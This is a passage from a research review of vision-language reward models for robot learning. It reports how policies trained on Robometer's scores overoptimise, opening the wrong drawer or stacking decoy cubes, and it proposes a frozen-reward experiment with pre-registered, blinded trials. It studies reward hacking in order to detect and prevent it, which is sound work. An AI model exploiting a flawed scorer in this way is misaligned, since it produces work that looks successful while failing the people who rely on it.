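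Harder optimisation can also make success fall. As β shrinks, the highest scores dominate the weights, so the result depends on which outcome scores highest. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simpler form of training, which leaves the policy network unchanged and only learns which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed it. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Gao and colleagues saw the same overoptimisation in language models. A developer who stopped earlier might have seen success and wrong-object failures rise together and concluded that training was going well.

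### Predictions made before training

On the stacking task, Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions before they trained anything. This is a stronger test of their explanation than checking whether it fits results they already had.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position and little by its colour, so it would usually stack the other cube if the two swapped places. A decoy stack therefore took the place of a correct stack, and these were the two outcomes to compare. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. The formula therefore predicted that decoy stacks would increase when a similar-looking reddish decoy was in the second position, but not when the cubes swapped places. In a third arrangement, the correct cube was in the first position, and training alternated between the reddish decoy and a blue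 one. The formula again predicted no increase, because stacks made with the cube in the first position scored higher overall.

All three predictions held. The frozen reward model, Robometer, had a known bias, but it produced a bad policy only in the flagged arrangement. There, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer eliminated wrong-object stacks, and the policies reached 88% and 84% success.

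The same comparison can serve as a check before any training. A developer runs the starting policy once, labels the outcomes, scores the videos and sees whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies, and the predictions were correct in all nine, although they made two of them after training.

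The difficult step is deciding which attempts compete. In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two would have raised a false alarm. Choosing the right comparison required knowing that this policy chose by position. That is feasible to work out for a small policy with two cubes, but it could be much harder for a foundation model in a cluttered kitchen.

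### Changing the pictures instead of the reward model

To find out why Robometer scores the wrong drawer so highly, Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts, changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", every kind of drawer attempt scored close to zero, so the instruction does affect the score. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer apparently detects that the task is to open a drawer but not which drawer. RoboReward 8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

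The repair leaves the reward model frozen and edits the images. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-renders the eight frames and sends them to Robometer. If an attempt opened only the upper drawer, the frames now show that drawer in its original position, so there is nothing to reward. The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

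Training on these edited images raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the three resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

Two controls help to identify the cause. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the second rendering was not responsible for the improvement. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the policy much worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that. The repair needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it cannot be used when training directly on a physical robot. With the same weights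 and instruction, the reward model gave a usable or harmful reward depending on what was in the images.

### A stable ranking and a more common failure

The most important result for designing the proposed experiment comes from the warm-start study. Before training, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.365, so Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer higher. After training on Robometer, the AUROC was 0.401. The first figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so there is no sign of a real change.

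Meanwhile, wrong-object failures rose from 16.6% to 20.4% of attempts, and from about 22% to 30% of all failures. Robometer was no worse at telling the two outcomes apart than at the start, but the policy produced more of the kind of attempt that Robometer had misjudged all along.

Someone who tracked only this AUROC across policy generations would conclude that nothing had changed. The AUROC for successes against all failures would not have revealed the problem either. It was 0.813 across the whole warm-start study, because easy failures outnumber wrong-object ones. The share of failures that pass a fixed threshold would probably have risen, but an experimenter could not tell from that rise alone whether the reward model had become less reliable on familiar behaviour or was scoring more of the kind of failure it already misjudged. The people who judge the rollouts therefore need to record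 what kind of failure occurred as well as whether the robot succeeded.

### How far the results reach

Luo and colleagues chose scenes with a tempting wrong object, so their results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary robot work. Even in these scenes, the experiments with 24 noise patterns found a clear increase in wrong-object failures in only 11 of 29 combinations of task, reward model, training run and decoy. Training against a third reward model, LIV, which compares the final image with the instruction, never clearly increased these failures on the drawer task but did so in all four stacking runs with the blue decoy.

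Each policy had also learned only a single task, and on the drawer task, success stayed below 50% in every run that retrained the policy network. A robot foundation model may start out choosing the right drawer more often, so training on the score would have fewer wrong-drawer attempts to amplify. But it may also be skilled enough to complete the wrong action neatly when it misreads an instruction. The drawer study does not show which effect would be larger.

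Each policy also went through only one round of training. In the warm-start study, Luo and colleagues did test checkpoints after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of attempts, and both success and wrong-object failures rose at every step. These checkpoints form a short series of improving policies under a frozen scorer, but they all came from the same starting network and trained on the score being tested. Successive foundation models can differ in architecture and training data, and their developers may never have used Robometer.

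## Evidence from physical trials judged by people or sensors

Several groups compare unrelated robot foundation models on shared physical robots, with people judging whether each attempt succeeded. These projects rank policies and don't test reward models, but they provide policies of different strengths, common conditions, and outcomes that don't depend on a reward model's score, all of which the proposed experiment needs.

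### Paired trials at seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of seven universities that all have the same robot platform, DROID. It has a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why.

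A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability. If the abilities are *a* and *b*, the probability that an evaluator prefers the first policy is

1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

The model gives two equally able policies a 50% chance each of winning a comparison. It assumes that all comparisons happen under the same conditions, which is false when evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of a task and for how well a policy suits it.

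To check the ranking, RoboArena's evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task after each of the 612 pairwise comparisons, producing 4,284 rollouts in which all seven policies attempted every task. Rankings from the pairs alone matched the ranking from all the rollouts more closely than rankings from a conventional test, which used 44 attempts per policy on 17 fixed tasks. This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking comes from the same tasks and evaluators. The full set of rollouts is more useful than the ranking for testing a reward model.

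The progress score reflects the most progress a policy made at any point, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off could still score highly despite failing the task. Robometer's last-frame score should be low for that attempt. Anyone comparing the two scores would count the difference as an error, even though both may be correct.

The preferences measure success even less directly. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

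### A larger network and a set of fixed tasks

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended this approach to four kinds of robot: the low-cost SO-101 arm, the Franka arm in its DROID set-up, the two-armed Bimanual-YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid. They ran the trials from 17 September to 28 October 2026 in places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories.

The *Open Track* has 5,699 blinded comparisons from 124 sites. As in RoboArena, evaluators invent the tasks and watch two unnamed systems attempt each one. The systems are five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models. The general-purpose models use the camera images to choose one movement at a time. They can signal that a task is complete, but only the evaluator's judgement counts towards the results.

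Evaluators also rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The ranking uses a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, in which

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

A preference alone records a tie whether both policies fail or both succeed. In the Rasch model, two failures are evidence that the task is hard, and two successes are evidence that it is easy. The human rating is only a starting estimate of difficulty, which the results can change.

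No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six categories of open task, which range from picking up objects to using tools. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks with difficulty ratings of 1 to 4 and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Average progress in failed attempts fell from 56.6% to 3.5% between the same two groups. An archive of very hard tasks would therefore contain many failures but few that a reward model might wrongly score as successes.

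The *Fine-tune Track* uses five fixed tasks per robot. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of the five VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations per task, collected on the same robot and at the same site as the later trials. They gave each policy 25 trials per task. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 93.6% of trials on Bimanual-YAM and 84.0% on the Franka arm. On the humanoid, no policy completed any task.

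The gap between 13% and 93.6% comes from differences in tasks and training as well as in policies. A policy's rank also depends on the track. π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs on the Franka arm in the Open Track but first after fine-tuning. Ranking policies by strength therefore only makes sense for a stated set of tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the open rankings depended on particular sites by repeatedly splitting the sites into two groups and ranking the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs of systems for the Franka arm and for Bimanual-YAM, but on only 59% for the SO-101, compared with an average of 50% for random rankings. A large network of sites can produce a fairly stable ranking, but size alone doesn't guarantee one.

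### Failures of stronger policies

The Fine-tune Track also gives some evidence about which kinds of failure remain as policies improve. In one task, the Franka arm had to close a laptop. A VLA called G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials, but in 24 it never got the lid halfway down. MolmoAct2 fully closed the lid in 7 trials and nearly closed it in 17 of the 18 it failed. π0.5 succeeded in 17 trials and nearly closed the lid in the other 8.

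These near misses could plausibly cause false positives, because a lid with a small gap could look much like a closed one in eight frames from a distant camera.

The published averages allow a rougher check across tasks. If a successful attempt counts as 100% progress, a policy's success rate and overall average progress determine the average progress of its failed attempts. Each cell in this table gives the policy's success rate, then the average progress of its failed attempts, leaving out trials that never ran.

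| Policy's rank on that robot | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 37%, 29% | 16%, 34% | 20%, 49% |
| Fourth | 40%, 31% | 41%, 31% | 30%, 36% |
| Third | 59%, 31% | 42%, 24% | 50%, 45% |
| Second | 78%, 35% | 54%, 52% | 75%, 56% |
| First | 82%, 38% | 84%, 45% | 94%, 56% |

On all three robots, the two strongest policies got further in their failed trials than the other three policies did. The differences are small on the SO-101, and the last cell for Bimanual-YAM includes only eight failures, seven of them from stacking cups. The policies also failed on different tasks, which could explain part of the pattern. A failure that gets further isn't always harder to recognize, because a robot that has stacked one of two cups has clearly not finished. Still, the pattern supports the idea that stronger policies' failures are harder to score.

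### Time limits and speed

A success rate also depends on how long the robot is given. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) timed each successful operation as a Franka arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Its main result is a curve, *F*(*t*), which gives the probability that the robot completes an operation within *t* seconds.

The curve distinguishes attempts that can no longer succeed from those that run out of time. If the robot loses an object outside its workspace, Arkhangelskiy records the time to success as infinite, so the curve never reaches 100%. If time runs out while the robot could still have succeeded, the record shows only that success would have taken longer than the time observed.

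People operated the same robot by remote control to provide a reference. Each policy's speed relative to theirs is

average human time / average policy time,

with every time capped at 240 seconds. Suppose that a policy completes half its operations in 20 seconds and irretrievably drops the other objects. Its average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 240, or 130 seconds. If a person always takes 10 seconds, the policy's relative speed is about 8%. The best of the four policies that Arkhangelskiy tested took roughly seven times as long per operation as people did.

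Here too, the ranking of the policies depends on the measure. The ACT policy came third by average time but first by the probability of beating the human time on a randomly chosen operation. Speed is also hard for a reward model to judge from eight evenly spaced frames without timestamps. If an experimenter counts slow attempts as failures, the reward model will probably pass many of them, even if it recognises the final state perfectly.

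*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes a more centralised approach, testing policies on a shared fleet of physical robots. Arkhangelskiy notes that neither RoboChallenge nor RoboArena gives confidence intervals for its rankings.

Robots of the same model can behave differently. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) points to variation in hardware and calibration, and reports tests on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each robot for every policy and task. If a stronger policy happened to run on the better-calibrated robot, part of its apparent strength would come from the calibration.

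### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

In both large networks, the person running a comparison also judges it. Hiding the policies' identities stops evaluators from favouring a well-known one, but they can still make mistakes or apply different standards. Wan and colleagues consider human judgements the labels closest to what a task is meant to achieve, but warn that they can be subjective or inconsistent.

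Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often two people would disagree about the same attempt. The comparison between groups of sites can't show this either, because the groups judged different attempts.

A simple percentage of agreement would not be enough either. If a policy succeeds 93.6% of the time, two raters who hand out "success" at that rate without watching will agree on 88% of attempts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

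kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Raters who agree on 95% of attempts have a kappa of about 0.90 for a policy with a 40% success rate, but only 0.58 for one with a 93.6% success rate. Percent agreement can therefore make raters look equally reliable for both policies, even if they judge the stronger policy's few failures much less reliably.

This matters because a constant human error rate can create a false widening gap. Suppose that a frozen reward model passes 90% of real successes and 10% of real failures for every policy. Suppose also that raters mistakenly label 5% of successes as failures, but never make the opposite mistake, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. If *s* is the true success rate, the measured false positive rate is

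(0.10 × (1 − *s*) + 0.90 × 0.05 × *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + 0.05 × *s*).

The denominator is the share of attempts that raters call failures, including successes they mislabel. The numerator is the share that raters call failures but the reward model passes.

| True success rate | True false positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% | 23% |
| 93.6% | 10% | 44% |

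Neither the reward model nor the raters have changed. The measured false positive rate rises because a stronger policy has fewer real failures, so successes that raters mislabel as failures make up a larger share of the failures they record. Any study that finds a rising false positive rate needs to rule out this effect first.

To check the labels, a second blinded rater should review every attempt that the first called a failure, plus a random sample of the successes. A strong policy fails so rarely that reviewing every failure takes little time. If raters recheck only the attempts where they disagreed with the reward model, their final labels depend partly on its score.

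People can also mistake a failed attempt for a success, which can hide a real problem. A person watching a recording sees the same images as the reward model and may miss the same gap under a laptop lid. Someone standing beside the robot can look from another angle and lift the lid after the attempt to check whether it was shut.

### Checklists and measurements

A checklist makes it easier for raters to apply the same standard. In RoboColosseum's laptop task, a robot earns one point for starting to lower the lid, a second for getting it halfway down, a third for leaving only a visible gap and a fourth for closing it. A trial counts as a success only if the robot earns the fourth point. Recording these points would let an experimenter compare the reward model's scores for near misses and early failures separately, and see whether false positives rose because the proportion of near misses changed.

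Checklists give every point equal weight, even if one step is much harder than another. In RoboColosseum, evaluators may stop a trial that could damage the robot or an object, and the stopped trial receives no progress points and counts as a failure. A reward model might reasonably give the unfinished motion some credit, so anyone using the recordings should separate these trials from ordinary failures.

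For some tasks, instruments can replace most of the human judgement. Luo and colleagues use a 54 mm threshold for drawer opening in simulation, and a physical version would need only a cheap distance sensor. For their stacking task, the simulator checks that the cube is within 6 mm of the correct position, is tilted by no more than 20 degrees, and touches the block but not the gripper. Checking all this on a physical robot would require sensors or careful tracking.

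Recording the distance is better than recording only whether it passed the threshold. Wan and colleagues describe formal scoring rules that give each attempt a margin, positive if it meets the requirement and negative if it falls short. An opening of 50 mm would have a margin of −4 mm, a near miss, while a closed drawer would have −54 mm.

Researchers can also use distances to check whether a result depends on an arbitrary threshold. Luo and colleagues repeated their analysis of wrong-drawer openings with thresholds from 5 to 50 mm instead of the original 20 mm. At every threshold tested, the rate of these failures was 7.9 to 10.9 percentage points higher after training on Robometer's score than after training on true completion.

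The physical drawer trials required an opening of 6 cm, while RoboColosseum's drawer task requires 70% of the drawer's full travel, held for at least one second. For a drawer with 20 cm of travel, a 6 cm opening would succeed under the first rule but earn only two of the four points on RoboColosseum's checklist. The instruction "open the drawer" doesn't specify which rule applies, so part of a reward model's measured error may come from how the experimenter defined success.

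Luo and colleagues say that someone reset the drawers before each physical trial and returned the upper one to a marked position. They also chose their main comparison before the first trial. But they don't say who labelled the outcomes, how that person measured the opening or whether the person knew which policy had run. These omissions are unlikely to affect the main result, since it's easy to see when the wrong drawer has been pulled out by another 2 cm, but they would be serious in a test about near misses.

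Some tasks can't be scored by measurement. Wan and colleagues note that rules are easy to apply repeatedly, but only once the necessary information about objects and positions is available. A distance sensor can't measure how neatly a towel is folded, so two blinded human raters are probably a better choice for that task than an elaborate rule that measures the wrong thing.

### When a learned classifier supplies the outcome

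AutoEval, a 2025 system from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, removes most of the human work from physical trials. A learned policy resets the scene after each attempt, and a vision-language model fine-tuned on labelled images classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

The classifier never uses Robometer's score, but both judge from images and build on vision-language models, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy fails 20 times, and both systems pass 5 of these failures because they look like successes. Robometer's actual false positive rate is 25%. But the classifier has labelled those 5 attempts as successes, so only 15 failures remain in the data. Robometer passes none of them, so its measured false positive rate is zero.

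The problem may grow with stronger policies, since the classifier, like the reward model, learned from images collected earlier. If both became less accurate together, they could continue to agree, and the experimenter would not notice the decline. AutoEval's resetting system could still run the trials and save the recordings, while people or sensors determine the outcomes.

### Scoring old recordings

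A researcher could try much of the proposed comparison without running a robot. They would take an archive of recordings with human or physical labels, score every video with one frozen reward model, and calculate the false positive rate for each policy. This would mainly require computing time. It comes close to the full experiment, except that the researcher can't control how the trials were run.

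RoboArena's 4,284 rollouts are probably the best place to start, because all seven policies attempted every task. A researcher can find tasks on which both a weak and a strong policy failed, and compare the scores of two failures with nearly the same task and scene. These will tend to be hard tasks, since the strong policy failed too, so the comparison may leave out near misses on easier ones. Because the scores record maximum progress, the researcher would also need to determine each rollout's final outcome, preferably by having people rewatch the videos.

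This archive's main weakness is that it overlaps with the training data of Robometer and RoboReward. TOPReward had no such training, so it is less vulnerable, but it scores failed attempts less accurately. The seven policies are also closely related and date from 2025 or earlier, so they cover only a narrow range of robot behaviour.

RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track avoids most of the overlap because its trials ran after Robometer and RoboReward first appeared. All five policies attempted the same tasks on the same type of robot, and their success rates on Bimanual-YAM range from 20.0% to 93.6%. From weakest to strongest, the policies have at most 84, 63, 63, 31 and 8 recorded failures there. If the reward model passed two of the strongest policy's eight failures as successes, its true rate of such errors for that policy could be anywhere from about 7% to 59%. Nguyen and colleagues have released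 the training demonstrations, but a researcher would first need to check whether the trial recordings are also available.

The Open Track has far more recordings, about 11,400, but only two systems attempted each task. The server also chose pairs partly by how uncertain their ranking was, so different systems faced different tasks.

Testing policies on different mixes of tasks can make a comparison misleading even when the labels are perfect. Suppose that a reward model wrongly passes 5% of failures with cups and 30% of failures with drawers, whichever policy is running. A weak policy fails 80 times with cups and 20 times with drawers, so its overall false positive rate is 10%. A strong policy fails 20 times with each, so its rate is 17.5%. If both policies had the same mix of tasks, the rise results from the strong policy's improvement with cups. If evaluators gave the strong policy more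 drawers, the rise does not reflect its strength. An archive with matching tasks can distinguish these explanations. Without them, the comparison needs a statistical adjustment that may be wrong.

PhAIL offers public videos, robot data and event labels for about 990 episodes. Each episode contains many separate object movements, so a researcher would have to cut the videos into single operations before scoring them. PhAIL includes 396 episodes in which people controlled the robot. These would help test the opposing hypothesis, that reward models are more accurate on competent motion, because people complete the same task on the same equipment much faster than any of the policies.

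The drawer study is the smallest useful archive. Luo and colleagues used frozen Robometer to score the video of every physical trial, and they plan to release all the videos. They break down the scores by outcome for the starting policy. The same breakdown for the policies trained on true completion would allow a direct before-and-after comparison, with no training on Robometer's score in between.

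That comparison would probably be too small to settle much. If wrong-drawer openings still averaged 0.59 and other failures 0.01, the average failure score would rise from about 0.06 to 0.08 because wrong-drawer openings made up a slightly larger share of failures. Ten such openings before training and twelve after are too few to establish a difference that small. But the calculation would take minutes, and a much larger rise would suggest that Robometer had become worse at scoring the failures themselves.

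In all these archives, newer policies tend to have newer recordings, and evaluators may have moved cameras, replaced worn grippers or become stricter in the meantime. RoboArena limits the effect of such changes by running the policies in each pair one after the other. Where an archive lacks such pairs, a researcher can check whether the reward model's error also changed for an old policy that evaluators ran again later. If no policy was run at both dates, a researcher can't tell from the recordings whether the newer policy is better or the laboratory changed.

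A retrospective study is worth doing before anyone pays for new robot trials. A large rise in errors within matched tasks, on recordings newer than the reward model, would be good evidence of a widening gap. Finding no rise would be less informative, because the strongest policies in these archives have few recorded failures and some archives contain policies used to train the reward model.

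## How the frozen-reward experiment would be run

A laboratory that runs new robot trials could take much of its procedure from published work. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Published precedent? |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the reward model and every setting that affects its scores | Yes |
| 2. Publish a dated plan before the first trial | Yes |
| 3. Run all policy generations in random order, from matched starting positions, with their identities hidden | Yes |
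| 4. Run an old policy again whenever a new one joins the test | In part |
| 5. Label every rollout before scoring any video | No, a proposal |
| 6. Score the same videos with refreshed reward models and several frozen ones | In part |

### Freezing the reward model

The camera and the choice of frames must stay fixed along with the reward model's weights, because changing them can also change a score. The drawer study is a good model, in which Luo and colleagues fixed all of the following for Robometer.

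| What to fix | Setting in the drawer study |
|---|---|
| Weights and base model | Robometer-4B at one stored revision, with its vision-language model |
| Prompt | "open the middle drawer" |
| Camera | A third-person camera that the policy does not use |
| Frames | Eight, evenly spaced from first to last |
| Output | Success probability at the last frame |
| Threshold | 0.5, for counting failures with high scores |

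Robometer, the reward model by Liang and colleagues, can output a progress estimate or a success probability, and Hugging Face's documentation gives the progress estimate as the default. This choice is easy to overlook, so two laboratories could both report using Robometer but measure different things. The threshold is not standard either, since Robometer's own training recipe uses 0.6. A reasonable rule would be to choose the threshold from pilot rollouts of the weakest policy and then keep it fixed.

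The reward model's separate camera is especially useful for testing a series of policies, because it can stay where it is even if a newer policy needs its own cameras in different places.

The same stored weights can give different scores after a software update. To check for this, Luo and colleagues rescored 32 stored episodes in a second software installation. Every Robometer score matched exactly, as did the success probabilities at all eight frames. With a sample of 32, up to about 9% of all episodes could still have mismatched scores. But a change such as a different way of resizing images would probably alter nearly every score, so a small sample should catch it. Experimenters should repeat this check before every scoring session.

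Open weights suit the experiment better than a hosted model because the laboratory can keep its own copy, while the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. The laboratory would give up some accuracy, since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI hosts, ranked attempts better than Robometer in the *FLORA* results. A hosted model could still serve as an extra scorer. Scoring needs only the recordings, so the laboratory could collect all the videos first and submit them within a day or two. But it couldn't count on being able to repeat the measurement later or add next year's policy to the series.

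### Writing the plan down first

*Pre-registration* means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting data. It matters here because the result can depend on the measure, and experimenters who choose the measure afterwards can choose the answer. The plan should fix:

- the tasks, with their exact instructions, objects, starting positions and time limits
- the success criteria
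- the order of the policies, taken from separate pilot trials
- the grounds for excluding a rollout
- the number of rollouts per policy and task
- the main measure of error
- the decision rule, meaning the result that would count as a widening gap.

RoboColosseum already does the first two. For each fixed task, Nguyen and colleagues write a card with the instruction, objects, setup, success criteria and time limit. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) add that the person who designs the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, which makes gaps in the criteria easier to notice. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the attempt as a failure and one as a success.

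Other questions can stay exploratory, such as why the reward model misjudged a particular rollout or how a newly released reward model scores the videos. The plan only has to label them that way, so that readers don't mistake a pattern found afterwards for a prediction.

Machine learning has a short history of pre-registration. *The pre-registration workshop*, a 2021 call from the major machine learning conference NeurIPS, invited papers that described an experiment but contained no results. Reviewers would judge the protocol, and the researchers would run it after acceptance. The call followed a 2020 pilot, whose papers appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. A less demanding option is the template in Hofman and colleagues' *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), with which researchers fix the question, variables, data, metrics and baselines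 before using the test data.

Three robot-learning papers from autumn 2026 show what registration can achieve. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) lists whether each registered test passed or failed. In one test, the predicted order of success rates had to score at least 0.8 against the real order. It scored 0.74, so the paper reports the test as failed. Without a cut-off fixed in advance, 0.74 could easily have been taken for good agreement.

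*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) records a different kind of verdict, that one comparison could not be settled with the available budget. A frozen-reward experiment may well need that verdict too, since strong policies produce few failures. The paper also reports how long before the data each rule entered version control, which ranges from 12 minutes to about five hours for the rules with a clear lead time. A 12-minute lead shows that the rule came first, but not that the researchers had no idea what the data would look like. Authors can also set the date of a version-control entry themselves, so a public registry that records the upload time is better evidence.

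The main test in the third paper, *Externalise the Memory* (2026), required both statistical significance and a gain of at least 10 percentage points in success rate. The researchers found that the task environment restarted itself after 24 seconds without notifying the program that ran the episodes. Before the next runs, they registered a second success rate that counted only successes before the restart. This is a good way to handle an unforeseen problem, but the plan went through at least 16 amendments, and a reader has to work through them to find out what was fixed at the start.

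Registration does not oblige researchers to publish unwelcome results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which itself reports a negative result, notes that this *file-drawer problem* remains. The NeurIPS format deals with it better, because reviewers accept the paper before the results exist. They can also find design errors before the experiment takes up weeks of robot time.

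### Running the policies

The most complete example of how to run the physical trials comes from Toyota Research Institute. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. They ran 1,800 blind trials on physical robots, grouped into *bundles*. In each bundle, every policy attempts the task once from the same starting arrangement of objects, in random order, before the operator sets up the next arrangement. As in the drawer trials, a change in lighting then affects all the policies about equally.

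In the frozen-reward experiment, each bundle would contain one rollout from every policy generation. This avoids two problems with the looser method in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), which divides the policies into groups and shuffles all of a group's trials into one queue. A queue can, by chance, put many of one policy's trials early in the day. Policies in different groups also never share a queue, so a comparison between them could reflect changes in the laboratory.

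Hiding the policies' identities takes little extra work. In *Being-H0.7* (2026), all the policies run through one server, and the operator records success without knowing which policy is active. An operator may still recognise a weak policy from its fumbling or a large one from its pauses, so experimenters could ask operators and raters to guess the generation after each rollout. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and experimenters should give physical measurements of success more weight than human judgements.

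Matching the starting positions matters because success can depend heavily on them. In a shirt-folding test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that two policies always succeeded from three of five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. At Toyota, operators laid a transparent image of the intended scene over the live camera picture and lined up the objects with it. The overlay worked well for flat objects but distorted tall ones, and operators still sometimes misplaced an object, left one out or used a similar but incorrect one. Photographing the scene before each rollout would let someone find these mistakes later.

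Some arrangements can't be reproduced. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 28 matched blocks of trials on a physical robot. The researchers excluded five more, all of which started with a pot lid on a mat, because they could not restore the layout reliably. They excluded these blocks before scoring, so the results could not influence the choice. The frozen-reward plan should also exclude such arrangements before scoring, dropping the whole bundle of trials for each one so that every generation is tested on the same arrangements.

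Operators would also record each rollout for a fixed time, stopping early only if the robot moved dangerously. The Toyota operators ended a rollout when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously or stopped making progress. That was sensible for comparing policies, but here it would let a person's judgement of success determine where the video ends, and therefore which eight frames Robometer receives.

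A fixed recording time has a drawback too, because speed alone could affect the score. In a 60-second video, eight evenly spaced frames are about 8.6 seconds apart. If a strong policy finishes in 15 seconds, only the opening frame and one other come from before it finishes. A slower policy would fill more of the frames with movement. The experimenters could register the full recording as the main analysis, then score the videos again after cutting each one at the point where the robot's log shows that it stopped moving.

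Barreiros and colleagues found an error in how they had prepared some training data only after the evaluation, and repeating the physical trials would have cost too much. The frozen-reward experiment is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because it tests the reward model. A policy with a flaw in its training is still usable as long as it doesn't change during the experiment and the experimenters measure how often it succeeds.

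### Repeating an old policy

If every policy exists at the start, the bundles already repeat the older policies throughout the experiment. A new generation that appears months later is harder to compare with them, because by then a gripper may have worn or someone may have moved a lamp.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw this with one of their shirt-folding policies, which succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After they reorganised the laboratory, they ran it again from the same starting arrangements, and it failed all eight times. If nothing had changed, the chance of all 13 successes falling in the first 20 of the 28 runs would be about 1 in 500. A new policy first tested after the reorganisation might have looked weak for reasons unrelated to the policy.

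Published studies do not always test all their policies in the same period. Luo and colleagues tested three drawer policies, trained on edited images, on the robot after their main trials had ended, and compared the results with the earlier ones. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, two of the five policies ran later than the other three, but all five then ran together on three additional blocks. Those shared blocks give at least a small check on whether conditions had changed.

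Whenever a new generation joins, the oldest and most recent earlier policies would run again in the same bundles. The experimenters should compare both these policies' success rates and the reward model's errors on them with the earlier results, because a new lamp could shift the reward model's scores without affecting success.

Old policies vary from one rollout to the next, so rerunning them will reveal only fairly large changes. Scripted movements would be a more sensitive check. The robot could repeat one recorded motion that opens a drawer fully and another that stops just short of the required distance. If the scores for these two motions drift while the stored videos still get their original scores, the cause is in the room or the camera, not the software.

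### Labels before scores

People or instruments then decide whether each rollout succeeded, using the methods already described. The raters should not know the reward model's score, because it could sway them, as the proposed grades probably swayed the label checker for RoboRewardBench. The simplest safeguard is for the laboratory to finish all the labels and store a dated copy before running the reward model.

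Toyota's trials suggest how many labelling errors to expect. Barreiros and colleagues had a separate group of people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of the checked rollouts, or roughly 17.

That rate is low for measuring success, but it could still distort the error rate on a strong policy's few failures. Suppose a policy truly fails in 6% of its rollouts and, in the worst case, all the disagreements are successes that raters recorded as failures. More than a quarter of the recorded failures would then be wrong, so the second rater needs to check every recorded failure.

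Once the labels are final, the frozen reward model scores all the videos in one session and in mixed order. The laboratory should keep the original recordings and release them if it can. The archive for the Toyota study, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), contains about 1.4 megabytes of tables, which are useful for checking the statistics, but no videos for a reward model to score. Nguyen and colleagues blur faces in their recordings to protect privacy. If the reward model scored some videos before blurring and others after, the difference could affect the scores.

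### Adding a refreshed reward model

Reward model developers might object that they update their models as policies improve, so an experiment with a frozen one would measure a problem that doesn't occur in practice.

In practice, every reward model is frozen between updates, and many users never update theirs. The Hugging Face version of Robometer can score videos but does not support further training, so its users keep the published weights until a new release.

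The objection still applies to a well-resourced laboratory that retrains often. To address it, the experiment would add a *refreshed* reward model, retrained before each new policy generation, and run it on the same videos as the frozen one. Wan and colleagues describe a related practice in reinforcement learning called PEBBLE, which learns from human preferences and relabels its stored experience whenever its reward model changes. Comparing a frozen reward model with a refreshed one across a series of robot policies is a proposal.

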